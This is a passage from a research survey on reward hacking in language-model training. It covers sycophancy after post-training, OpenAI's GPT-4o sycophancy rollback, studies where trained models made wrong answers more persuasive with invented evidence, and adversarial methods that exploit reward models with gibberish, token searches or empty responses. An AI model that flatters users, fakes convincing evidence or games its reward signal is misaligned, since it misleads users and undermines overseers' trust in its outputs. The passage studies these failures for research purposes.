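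More recent measurements support a link between sycophancy and post-training, the stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 checkpoints from five families of open models. The tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models but present in every post-trained checkpoint. When the objection named an alternative answer, most post-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. Post-training includes imitation of example responses as well as optimization for preferences, so this result alone does not show that reward models are the cause.

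### Becoming more convincing without being right

Readers can see length and agreement in a response, but a policy can also learn to make a wrong answer look right. Wen and colleagues tested this on people who had played no part in the policy's training. In their question-answering task, a model received a long passage, a question and two possible answers, and had to choose one answer and argue for it. They trained a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters against either a task-specific reward model fitted to people's judgments of such arguments or a general one fitted to preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare responses from two models.

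The programming task had too few human judgments to fit a reward model. A pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests, so a 7-billion-parameter coding model earned a reward whenever its program passed the two easiest tests for a problem. The correlation between this proxy and human verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between two people's verdicts.

The researchers then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge answers from before and after training, with bonuses for correct verdicts.

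| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

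Correctness barely improved in any of the three setups. The last column covers only problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so it shows that the wrong answers had become more persuasive. The evaluators were no less careful than before. They used the full time on the reading task, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests.

Before training, the model's false arguments were often inconsistent, sometimes beginning with one answer and ending with the other. After training, they were more consistent and used invented evidence that looked more convincing. The coding model wrote tangled programs that people found hard to read, and its incorrect programs often passed all the evaluators' tests, which it had never seen. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the model improved at the tasks and its wrong answers misled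 people far less often. The flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, therefore seems to have made the model more misleading.

The most important finding for the milder view is that these exploits worked on people. If a policy had only found errors specific to the reward model, human approval would have fallen as its score rose, as happened with OpenAI's Reddit summaries. Only the two reading setups are relevant here, since the programming setup had no reward model. The readers had only three minutes for passages averaging 5,000 tokens, which most people could not read properly in that time. The results also come from 7-billion-parameter models from 2023, so they do not show how often much larger current models do the same.

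### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users and also endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's initial account, attributed this to too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller explanation. The company trains on several reward signals, and their relative weights shape the final behavior. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also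 believes that user ratings probably strengthened the shift toward sycophancy, because they can favor agreeable answers.

OpenAI's account supports the milder view with evidence from a real product. In small trials before the release, users seemed to like the model, so the new behavior pleased many of the people whose ratings helped to produce it. The account also complicates the claim that reward models pass on raters' weaknesses. The primary reward signal had been counteracting this weakness, so developers can evidently build a reward that discourages a trait users like. But OpenAI presented the explanation as an early assessment and published no measurements that separate the effects of each change.

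OpenAI's checks failed for a similar reason. Its standard evaluations looked good, and none of its release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because users had responded well.

### Policies that do not search for errors

Raters' tastes help to explain which traits training reinforces, but there is a separate argument for why a policy might not exploit a reward model's worse errors. In 2022, some alignment researchers argued that an agent need not be built to search for inputs that fool its grader. They criticized a design in which an agent considers many plans, a grader scores each one, and the agent carries out the plan with the top score. A more capable agent can search more widely, so it is more likely to find a plan that the grader badly overrates, and it will then choose that plan.

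An agent could instead act on goals and habits it acquired in training. A grader may have helped form them, but the agent does not consult the grader when deciding what to do, so it has no reason to look for the grader's blind spots. Similarly, a cook who learned from a critic's reviews can make good food without looking for dishes that would trick the critic. The critic may misjudge thousands of strange dishes, but this does no harm if the cook never thinks of making them.

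Much of this also applies to a policy trained on a reward model. The policy generates text from its learned probabilities without first comparing the scores of possible responses, and the reward model is usually not involved after training. So a policy can be trained on a reward model with many severe errors and still have no tendency to search for them.

But the argument is about the agent, and in RLHF the training procedure also selects for high scores. That selection produced the hotel reviews and the empty answers, though nothing suggests that either policy was looking for a flaw.

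The argument doesn't apply to best-of-N sampling, which scores many responses and keeps the top one, just as the criticized design does with plans. It would also fail for a policy that learned to predict the reward model's scores and used those predictions to choose its output.

### Limited optimization against any one reward model

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organization FAR AI, argues that a policy may have both the incentive and the ability to exploit a helper model, such as the reward model used to train it. Critics replied that this overstates the danger for RLHF. They accept that any reward model will break under enough optimization, but they think ordinary training needs only a limited amount of optimization before people provide new comparisons.

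In their view, a reward model only has to be right on average about what the current policy writes, and only until the next round of human feedback. Developers release the policy and not the reward model, so errors in scoring text that the policy never writes do no damage. If the policy starts to exploit an error, the bad text appears among the responses that people compare, and their choices correct the reward model. With a less robust reward model, developers need more human labels to get the same result, but performance declines gradually, and the KL penalty is a further safeguard.

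The BLEURT run shows why this is plausible. An error that raises the score on almost every prompt is easy to notice because it can appear so often. Two hotel reviews made up 36% of the translations, so a person who checked ten at random against their sources would have had about a 99% chance of finding at least one.

FAR AI's side largely accepts this for ordinary RLHF with repeated human feedback. At worst, the policy would jump from one exploit to another and never become useful, which is probably not very dangerous. The two sides disagree mainly about how many human labels are needed to correct the reward model. A modest number would be enough if a single correction taught the model to reject every translation that ignores its source, but the number could grow exponentially if each correction fixed only texts much like the one corrected. Since classifiers remain vulnerable even after deliberate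 training on adversarial inputs, FAR AI's side sees little reason to expect better from corrections that arise by chance.

The critics answer that RLHF already works with practical amounts of feedback and that larger models need less of it. Their opponents think this may not last. Today's training mostly brings out abilities that a model already has, but teaching it to do something better than any person would take many more updates, and people might not supply labels fast enough. They also worry that rewarding bad behavior even briefly could teach a policy habits that later training hides instead of removing. The critics expect a short period of exploitation to have little lasting effect.

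Neither side has measured how many extra labels a fragile reward model requires, but one proposal would make that possible. Developers would train a policy, collect human feedback on its responses and use that feedback to correct the reward model. They would then return the policy to its earlier weights, so that it kept nothing it had learned from faulty scores, and train it again. They would repeat this until people approved of the result, then count how many more labels they had needed than in normal RLHF.

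### Flaws that people share

The critics say their argument holds only if the policy does not fool the people giving feedback. Human comparisons can correct $R - H$, the network's mistake about its raters, but not $H - G$, the raters' own mistake. An exploit that follows human taste therefore persists through each round of new comparisons, and may grow stronger because the raters favor it again.

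This is the main objection to calling such exploits mild. Wen and colleagues consider exploits of only the training reward less harmful, because people who see the bad output can reject it. Developers usually discover that kind of failure by reading a few examples, but they may miss a persuasive error because they can be persuaded too. Evaluators in the reading task were persuaded by such errors even though they had money at stake.

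Automated detection did no better. A probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activations, had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them. When Wen and colleagues adapted the method to their own coding model, whose errors had become misleading without anyone intending it, the probe did little better than chance.

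The objection is weaker for length. Padding wastes a reader's time, but anyone can detect it by counting words, and developers can adjust the reward once they notice the trend. Sycophancy is harder to detect in a single conversation, though OpenAI noticed it within two days once very large numbers of people were using the model. Persuasive errors are the most troubling, because someone has to know the right answer to recognize them.

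Whether persuasive errors also count as adversarial inputs depends on which people the reward model is compared with. Most of the hurried readers accepted the trained model's wrong answers, so a reward model that also accepted them only shared those readers' mistake. But the correct answers came from readers with no time limit, and compared with them, the reward model was wrong about text that a person with enough time could have judged correctly.

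## What ordinary training finds compared with deliberate attacks on the same reward model

Most of the runs described so far used one kind of search on one reward model, which makes the kinds of search hard to compare. A policy that padded its answers may have trained against a more robust reward model than the one used to train the translation model that repeated a hotel review. A fair comparison needs ordinary training and a deliberate attack on the same reward model, which two studies have tried.

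### One training method with two different rewards

Bukharin and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as a gold judge so that they could check every score. The judge relabeled a public set of preference comparisons, and they trained two 8-billion-parameter reward models on the new labels. These two models differed only in the random order of their training data. One was the target, and the other provided a second score for comparison.

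They then trained two policies with the same reinforcement learning algorithm, both starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The over-trained policy maximized the target's score, as in ordinary RLHF. It performed best after 50 steps, but Bukharin and colleagues continued to step 150. The adversarial policy instead gained from responses that the target scored highly and the second model scored low:

$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ R_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

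Here $R_1$ is the target's score and $R_2$ is the second model's. The threshold $T(x)$ is the average score the target gives to the starting model's responses to the prompt, and $\lambda$ is 8, 10 or 12. The constant $C$ ensures that a response below the threshold always gets a lower reward than one above it.

The comparison also included two older attacks that edit existing text. TextFooler replaces words with synonyms, and StyleAdv rewrites a response in a style such as Shakespearean English.

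| Source of the responses | Loose test, training prompts | Strict test, training prompts | Loose test, new prompts | Strict test, new prompts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Over-trained policy | 8.3% | 2.9% | 7.6% | 1.3% |
| TextFooler | 9.6% | 0% | 18.8% | 0% |
| StyleAdv | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial policy | 99.3% | 92.9% | 100% | 100% |

The loose test requires only that the target and the gold judge disagree about which of two responses is better, while the strict test requires a very low gold score.

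Over-trained responses hardly ever passed the strict test. Bukharin and colleagues describe many of them as high-quality text with minor quirks, such as too much formatting, and not necessarily worse than the starting model's responses. The milder view predicts this. But 150 steps is a short run, even though it is three times the best length. The translation model that learned to write hotel reviews trained for thousands of updates, although updates in different systems are not directly comparable.

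TextFooler, an input search designed to fool classifiers, scored zeros on the strict test and produced nothing as bad as the over-trained policy's few worst responses. A decent answer usually remains decent when some of its words are replaced by synonyms. So an attack that edits text does not necessarily find more severe errors than ordinary training does.

### Three large reward models and human judges

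Bukharin and colleagues repeated the comparison on three leading reward models, this time with human judges. They trained the ordinary policy for 240 steps, again three times the best length. An attack succeeded when the judge preferred the response that the target reward model had scored lower. Four annotators, who did not know which method had produced a response, judged about 50 pairs per method and could mark two responses as similar in quality. Two language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 405B, judged responses to 128 prompts each. Each model saw every pair in both orders, and its preference counted only if it was the same both times.

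| Target | Judge | TextFooler | Over-trained policy | Adversarial policy |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | People | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | DeepSeek-R1 | 56% | 32% | 99% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Llama 405B | 2% | 14% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | People | 13% | 24% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | DeepSeek-R1 | 27% | 7% | 71% |
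| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Llama 405B | 1% | 3% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | People | 18% | 18% | 79% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | DeepSeek-R1 | 38% | 23% | 76% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Llama 405B | 2% | 19% | 82% |

People disagreed with the target reward model on about a fifth of the over-trained policy's pairs. With 50 pairs, the standard error is five or six points, so this rate is indistinguishable from the rate for synonym swaps. The disagreement may not reflect any exploit, because even a good reward model will often conflict with a particular person's choice. InstructGPT's labelers disagreed with one another on about 27% of comparisons.

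The adversarial policy's rates are far too high for that explanation. The policy also found a different flaw in each target. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt. The 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model rewarded long texts with nonsense in the middle, and the 340-billion-parameter one rewarded text without punctuation. Most of these responses are legible, but raters are unlikely to have wanted any of them, so the flaws come from the networks rather than from human taste.

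Llama 405B recognized only 24% of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model as failures, while people recognized 83%. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that adversarial responses can fool language-model judges too. These judges also found few failures in the over-trained policy. They may have missed some for the same reason, but people found few as well.

### What the adversarial policy gained from bad answers

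The two policies differed in more than how hard they searched. Splitting each score into gold reward and error gives $R_1 = G + E_1$ and $R_2 = G + E_2$. Above the threshold, the adversarial policy therefore maximizes

$$R_1 - \lambda R_2 = -(\lambda - 1)\,G + E_1 - \lambda E_2$$

With $\lambda = 10$, losing a point of quality lowers the over-trained policy's reward by one point but raises the adversarial policy's reward by nine, provided that the target's error grows enough to keep its score above the threshold.

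Bukharin and colleagues also removed parts of the attack, and the results fit this reading. With equal weights ($\lambda = 1$), quality drops out of the formula, leaving only $E_1 - E_2$, the disagreement between the two models. Strict success then fell from 92.9% to 16.4%. Without the threshold, strict success fell to zero, as expected, because the policy could then earn a high reward with text that both models scored low. Removing the filter that kept only responses with large disagreement lowered success to 73.3%. Bukharin and colleagues do not specify whether they removed the parts separately or cumulatively, so some of the fall to 16.4% may come from the missing filter.

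The large gap between the two policies shows that 150 or 240 steps of ordinary training did not lead to these errors, but not that training a policy's weights cannot reach them. The adversarial policy reached them with the same algorithm and starting model, and each kind of run took about 12 hours on 16 graphics processors. The adversarial run also used a second set of scores that helped distinguish bad responses from good ones.

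Disagreement between the two reward models became a useful sign of low quality only after the policy had moved away from normal text. Its correlation with the gold reward was −0.05 among the starting model's responses and −0.70 among the adversarial policy's responses, although the target reward model gave both groups similar scores.

The method can also miss bad responses that both reward models overrate, because training gives the adversarial policy no incentive to write them. An ordinary policy might still find these responses, because only the target model has to overrate them.

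### Edited solutions and optimized tokens

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar et al., 2026) compares a gradient-based attack with ordinary policy training. Both maximize the target's score, so neither is rewarded for low quality. The targets were three process reward models for mathematics. Two of them, the 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, estimate at each step the probability that the solution will succeed, and the researchers used the last estimate as the score of the whole solution. The third, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, is designed to find the first wrong step, so they used its lowest step score instead.

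Before optimizing anything, the researchers measured how eight kinds of edit affected the two 7-billion-parameter models' scores. GPT-4o made the edits to existing problems and solutions. Rephrasing, lengthening, shortening or reordering the text changed the average score by no more than 0.04, which is a good result because none of these edits affects whether the mathematics is right.

Edits that broke the logic had uneven effects. Changing the numbers in the question, so that the old solution no longer fitted, lowered the average Qwen score by 0.85 and the average Skywork score by 0.45. Adding an unfounded assumption to the reasoning lowered the Qwen score by 0.78 and the Skywork score by 0.15. Deleting the question lowered the Qwen score by only 0.07 and the Skywork score by 0.20.

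Pairing a solution with an unrelated question lowered the average score by 0.32 for Qwen and 0.20 for Skywork. These averages are hard to reconcile with the paper's description of Skywork as reliably penalizing such mismatches and Qwen as mostly missing them. The edit results also don't fully support the paper's conclusion that these models are "fluency detectors" and not reasoning verifiers, because the Qwen model's scores changed sharply when numbers were wrong.

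For the gradient attack, Tiwari and colleagues searched for one sequence of tokens that would raise the average score of eight flawed solutions to problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult competition for school students. The search starts with a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary at each position, so it can follow the reward model's gradient. Over 1,000 iterations, a growing penalty on spread-out distributions pushes each position toward a single token. The researchers then added the finished sequence to eight flawed solutions from the 2025 exam, which the search had not used.

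| Reward model | Solutions | No added tokens | 1 token | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Skywork, 1.5B | Used in the search | 0.237 | 0.289 | 0.576 | 0.954 |
| Skywork, 1.5B | Held out | 0.305 | 0.335 | 0.529 | 0.924 |
| Skywork, 7B | Used in the search | 0.287 | 0.222 | 0.352 | 0.346 |
| Skywork, 7B | Held out | 0.320 | 0.261 | 0.389 | 0.377 |
| Qwen, 7B | Used in the search | 0.658 | 0.355 | 0.354 | 0.437 |
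| Qwen, 7B | Held out | 0.287 | 0.309 | 0.282 | 0.245 |

The attack on the small Skywork model found a hundred tokens that raised the average score from 0.24 to 0.95. The same tokens raised the score on held-out solutions from 0.31 to 0.92. Most of the tokens were connecting words from mathematical writing and formatting marks. Adding text does not raise the score by itself, since the tokens the search started with lowered it to about 0.11. The optimized sequence is close to a universal exploit, at least for flawed solutions to problems of this kind.

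The larger Skywork model was much harder to fool. The best held-out gain against it was 0.07, which could easily be chance in a sample of eight.

### A policy trained on the small Skywork model

Tiwari and colleagues next trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on the 2024 problems, using only the small Skywork model's scores as its reward. The average score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but the share of correct answers never exceeded 3% to 4%, or about one of the exam's 30 problems.

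Ordinary training broke the same reward model that the optimized tokens had broken, but it produced different text. Tiwari and colleagues describe the policy's solutions as elaborate but flawed reasoning, whereas the optimized tokens are not natural writing. The tokens also raised scores more, lifting flawed solutions to 0.924 on the 2025 problems. The trained policy's own solutions averaged 0.641 on the same problems, up from 0.246 for the starting model.

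The choice of problems made exploitation likely. A model this small can solve almost none of them, so it had little chance of raising its score by getting better at mathematics. In terms of the earlier split, $G$ could hardly rise, and nearly all the available reward was in $E$. The result might have been different with problems that the policy could sometimes solve. Because accuracy started near zero, the run also can't show whether optimizing the score would have destroyed an ability the policy already had.

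### What paraphrasing removes

To find out what the policy had learned, the researchers had its solutions to the 2025 problems rephrased without changing the mathematics. If the score depended only on the reasoning, it should have stayed at 0.641. It fell to 0.472. This splits the gain over the starting model into two parts:

$$\underbrace{0.641 - 0.246}_{\text{total gain, } 0.395} = \underbrace{0.472 - 0.246}_{\text{survives, } 0.226} + \underbrace{0.641 - 0.472}_{\text{disappears, } 0.169}$$

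Tiwari and colleagues attribute the part that disappears, 43% of the total, to style. The edit tests partly support this, since rephrasing ordinary solutions lowered the larger Skywork model's score by only 0.02 on average, about an eighth of the drop here. However, the two figures come from different reward models, which weakens the comparison.

The content component, the part of the gain that survives paraphrasing, is not evidence of correct reasoning. A paraphrase keeps the number of steps, their order, the confident claims and the final answer, and any of these could raise the score of a wrong solution. The accuracy figures suggest that they did. The Skywork score is supposed to estimate the probability of success, so accurate scores for a policy that is right less than 4% of the time would average below 0.04. The starting model's 0.246 is already much too high, and nearly the whole gain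 of 0.395 is error.

The experiment also lacks a control for the paraphraser's style. The researchers compared rephrased solutions from the trained policy with the starting model's original solutions, so the difference of 0.226 includes any effect of that style. Rephrasing both sets would have removed this problem.

A fall in score after paraphrasing also does not show which kind of exploit the policy had found, because paraphrasing would remove either kind. The policy may have adopted a mathematical tone that many people find convincing, which would be a semantic exploit, or it may have used particular word sequences that mean nothing special to people. Human ratings of the solutions before and after paraphrasing could distinguish the two, since the ratings would also fall if people had found the tone convincing, but the study did not collect any.

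### The opposite result on the Qwen model

Gradient search failed to raise scores on the Qwen model. Even with the best optimized sequence, the training solutions scored below their original 0.658, and a 100-token sequence lowered the held-out average from 0.287 to 0.245. Policy training reached a perfect score of 1.0 within 100 steps, while accuracy dropped to zero. The policy had learned to write a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step, and then stop.

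The two methods worked under different constraints, so their results don't establish that policy training is the stronger attack on this model. The gradient search had to leave a flawed solution in place and could only insert tokens between the question and the solution. The policy wrote its whole response and could leave out the mathematics.

When the score is the minimum over steps, adding harmless steps to the end of a solution can't raise it, but replacing the low-scoring steps can. Suppose a solution's four steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8. The minimum is 0.2, the mean is 0.7 and the last score is 0.8. Adding four harmless steps at the end, each scoring 0.95, raises the mean to 0.825 and the last score to 0.95, but the minimum remains 0.2. Replacing the whole solution with one harmless sentence that scores 0.99 raises all three to 0.99.

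Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, prove the general rule. If $m$ new steps with mean score $\bar{u}$ follow $k$ steps with mean score $\bar{r}$, the mean changes by

$$\frac{m}{k+m}\,(\bar{u} - \bar{r})$$

while the minimum cannot rise. The proof covers only text added at the end. Tiwari and colleagues put their tokens before the solution for this reason, because a process reward model scores each step in light of what precedes it. The tokens could therefore have changed the score of the wrong step, but they could not remove it.

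Shihab and Afrin also attacked the same Qwen model with a search over text edits. They started from correct solutions to school arithmetic problems, changed the final answer to a wrong one and counted how often the score rose. With the mean as the score, 44 edits succeeded and the largest gain was 0.294, while only one edit succeeded with the minimum. The successful edits under the mean relied on padding, such as extra steps that supposedly verified the wrong answer. Padding without any content worked as well.

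On a harder set of problems, 41 edits succeeded when the reward was the mean of the step scores, and 19 succeeded when it was the minimum. The largest gain was 0.232 under the mean but only 0.020 under the minimum. Shihab and Afrin warn that the minimum gives no protection if an edit removes or rewrites the lowest-scoring step. A policy that writes its own response can always do this. They did not test gradient-guided or policy-guided attackers.

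The failed gradient search is weak evidence that the Qwen model is robust. The policy's empty sentence is much shorter than 100 tokens, and a search that could replace the whole solution might well have found it or something similar. Anyone who guessed the sentence could have confirmed the flaw with a single query. The edit tests had already produced a sign of this flaw, since the Qwen score hardly changed when the question was missing, and the empty sentence fits any question equally well.

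It is also doubtful whether this exploit is an error of the network. The sentence contains no mistake, and a person asked to mark wrong steps would find none, so the Qwen model may have done the task it was trained for. The researchers then used the absence of wrong steps as the whole reward, which is close to rewarding a cleaning robot for seeing no mess. The response fails both the reader test and the gold-reward test completely, but the reason is closer to Goodhart's law than to the hidden errors of an image classifier.

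Other groups have seen the same exploit. In *Stop Summation* (2025), policies trained on a process reward model ended up writing thanks, birthday greetings or nothing. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter policy trained on a supervised process reward model collapsed around iteration 30 into empty or very short responses. In another run, such trivial responses disappeared, but the policy still exploited the reward by putting its full solution into a single long step.

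An exploit that appears during training does not always come from a flaw in the reward model. *Stop Summation* attributes one case of responses collapsing into a single long step to the training algorithm, whose baseline penalized responses with more steps even when their total reward was the same.

The experiments of Tiwari and colleagues are small. Each average in the token attack covers eight solutions. Without any added tokens, the Qwen model gave the flawed 2024 solutions an average of 0.658 and the flawed 2025 solutions 0.287, a larger difference than most of the effects in the table. The researchers trained policies against all their reward models except the larger Skywork model, which had partly resisted the tokens. Training a policy against it could have shown whether a reward model that resists token attacks also resists exploitation by a trained policy.

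### Later attackers

Later studies have trained new attackers without adding an ordinary policy for comparison. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) trains a generator to corrupt correct steps of mathematical reasoning. The generator earns 1 point if the reward model accepts a wrong step, earns nothing if the model rejects it, and loses 1 point if the step is still correct. As with the adversarial policy of Bukharin and colleagues, good work lowers the attacker's reward. The reward model also learns, so the target does not stay frozen for long.

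In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train a policy to search for flaws in a frozen reward model while a second network learns to detect the exploits. One such policy, trained to game coding tasks, also became more sycophantic, although its reward did not directly encourage sycophancy. Deliberate attacks can therefore produce sycophancy, one of the mild traits that ordinary training is known to produce.

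Zhang and colleagues rewarded their attacker only with the target reward model's score, which comes closer to the missing comparison between ordinary training and deliberate attacks. However, they did not train a policy on the same reward model without the token mapping.

Tamber and colleagues ran text-edit attacks and ordinary RLHF on reward models of the same design. The edits fooled their standard 3-billion-parameter reward model in 93% to 99% of attempts, depending on the type of edit. When they trained a policy against the 8-billion-parameter version with a weak KL penalty, a language-model judge preferred the trained policy's responses 55.5% of the time and the starting model's 39.2% of the time. A reward model may therefore be good enough to improve a policy even if deliberate attacks nearly always fool it. Tamber and colleagues did not check how many of the trained policy's responses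 would count as successful attacks.

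## Whether starting from natural language explains the difference

Deliberate attacks mostly found stranger text than ordinary training did on the same reward model. One simple explanation is that the two methods start from different places. An ordinary policy starts as a fluent language model, which almost never samples gibberish, and it learns only from responses it samples. Training reinforces the fluent responses that score best, and the policy then samples more text like them, so the score rises while the responses stay readable. An attacker that edits tokens can submit any string for scoring, however unlikely a language model would be to write it.

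Starting from natural language can't explain the whole difference. Bukharin and colleagues started their adversarial policy and their over-trained policy from the same fluent model, so the difference between those two came from their rewards. But even the adversarial policy's responses were mostly legible, as we would expect if starting from a fluent model helps keep responses legible.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) say in *RL's Razor* that a policy that samples from its own distribution can learn only from outputs to which the base model already gives a non-negligible probability. This is true of the first batch but not of a whole run, because training changes the distribution. If a habit goes from appearing in one response in a hundred to appearing in every response, text with that habit becomes 100 times more likely. About 54 such changes would be enough to reach OpenAI's over-optimized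 Reddit summaries, which had a 1 in $10^{108}$ chance under the starting model.

The explanation also depends on the reward model, which has to score text partway between fluent language and gibberish lower than fluent text. Otherwise, training would move the policy from fluent language to gibberish. In an invented example, a fluent answer scores 17, the same answer with a few stray tokens scores 15, a half-scrambled version scores 2, and one particular string of gibberish scores 44. A policy that starts from the fluent answer loses reward when it adds stray tokens, so it stops adding them. If the stray tokens had raised the score to 17.5, training would have kept them and might have added more.

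### How small the KL penalty would have to be

The KL-penalized optimum gives a rough idea of how far gibberish is from ordinary text. It weights each response by its reference probability times $e^{R/\beta}$, so the odds of a gibberish string $g$ against an ordinary answer $a$ are

$$\frac{\pi^*(g \mid x)}{\pi^*(a \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(g \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)}\; e^{(R(g) - R(a))/\beta}$$

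The following figures are illustrative. Suppose the gibberish scores 26 points more than the ordinary answer, about the largest average lead that Zhang and colleagues' attack achieved over GPT-5. Suppose also that it is about 2,000 tokens long and that each token costs the reference policy ten nats more than a token of ordinary text would. The whole string is then about 20,000 nats less likely than the ordinary answer, and the odds become

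$$e^{-20{,}000 \,+\, 26/\beta}$$

The gibberish wins only if $\beta$ is below $26/20{,}000$, or about 0.0013. With $\beta = 0.1$, a 26-point lead offsets only 260 nats.

The threshold depends on the scale of the reward. If a developer divided all scores by ten before training, the lead would shrink to 2.6 points and the threshold to 0.00013. It is therefore hard to judge the strength of a penalty from $\beta$ without knowing how widely the scores vary.

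The calculation also compares one string with one answer, whereas a policy spreads its probability over many of each. If $e^{10{,}000}$ different strings of gibberish scored equally well, together they would have to make up only 10,000 nats against that single answer, and the threshold would double to 0.0026. That number of strings is possible, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows more than $e^{23{,}000}$ strings of 2,000 tokens. Ordinary answers also come in many versions, which pushes the threshold back down.

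Repetition could change the result more. Once a fragment has appeared several times in a row, a language model usually gives another repeat a high probability. If only the first 100 tokens of the gibberish were surprising and the rest repeated them, the gap would be about 1,000 nats and the threshold 0.026. This may help explain why ordinary training so often degenerates into loops, such as the holiday island's name in the BARTScore run, rather than random-looking text.

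Even a penalty well above the threshold may not be enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that KL penalties do not solve the problem when reward errors are heavy-tailed. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue on theoretical grounds that a KL penalty cannot reliably control an advanced agent if the reference policy is a Bayesian model that predicts what a trusted policy would do. They considered 2024 systems too weak to show this failure exactly, but found some signs of it when they trained a language model.

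### Why removing the penalty is not enough

With $\beta = 0$, the objective no longer refers to the starting model. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, notes that if a single response has the highest reward, the optimal policy outputs that response every time. If a reward model's top-scoring string is gibberish, the optimal policy without a penalty therefore outputs only that string.

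Yet the translation models that Yan and colleagues trained had no KL penalty, and the one trained on BLEURT settled on readable hotel reviews. The objective determines which policy would be best, but training may never find it. The direction of an average update is

$$\sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big(R(x,y) - b\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

so a response influences training in proportion to how often the policy writes it. In practice, the policy estimates this sum from a sample. At 512 responses per step, a million steps would yield about half a billion responses, or $e^{20}$. A string with a probability of $e^{-20{,}000}$ would almost certainly not be among them. Updates also change the probability of responses that the policy did not sample, because all responses depend on the same weights, but nothing directs those changes toward high-scoring gibberish.

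An idealized update separates the lack of samples from the lack of time. Suppose training could adjust every possible response at once, multiplying its probability by $e^{\eta R}$ at each step and then rescaling the total to 1. After $t$ steps the policy would be

$$\pi_t(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\eta t R(x,y)}$$

which is the KL-penalized optimum with $\beta = 1/(\eta t)$. Stopping early would therefore have the same effect as a penalty. With $\eta = 0.1$, a response one point better than another gains about 10% in relative odds per step, and the gibberish in the example would overtake the ordinary answer after about 7,700 steps. Real training adjusts only what it samples, so it might not get there in any number of steps unless a series of better-scoring intermediate texts led the way.

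### A policy that starts out writing gibberish

If starting from natural language keeps ordinary training away from gibberish, a policy that starts with gibberish should be able to find gibberish that scores well. Zhang and colleagues came closest to testing this, because they used a fixed token mapping to scramble the attacker's responses before scoring. Training still updated the attacker on the tokens it originally wrote.

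The researchers used two mappings. In the random permutation setup, the attacker was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It shares a vocabulary with the main target, a Llama-based Skywork reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2. The researchers shuffled this vocabulary once, leaving only the special control tokens in place, so an ordinary sentence became a string of unrelated word pieces. In the identity mapping setup, the attacker was Qwen3-8B, which has a different vocabulary. The researchers kept each token's number but looked it up in the reward model's vocabulary, where the same number stands for other text.

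The attacker trained on 10,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. At each step it wrote eight responses of up to 2,048 tokens to each of 64 prompts, and trained on their scores with $\beta = 0$. The researchers then tested it on 100 other prompts, with eight responses to each. They repeated both setups against a Qwen-based reward model from the same series, with the two attackers swapped.

| Reward model | Source of the responses | Average score | Share scoring above GPT-5's answer |
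|---|---|---:|---:|
| Llama-based | GPT-5 | 17.48 | – |
| Llama-based | Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| Llama-based | Attacker with identity mapping | 33.64 | 97.6% |
| Llama-based | Attacker with random permutation | 43.78 | 100% |
| Qwen-based | GPT-5 | 8.12 | – |
| Qwen-based | Random tokens | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Qwen-based | Attacker with identity mapping | 16.86 | 97.9% |
| Qwen-based | Attacker with random permutation | 14.81 | 92.9% |

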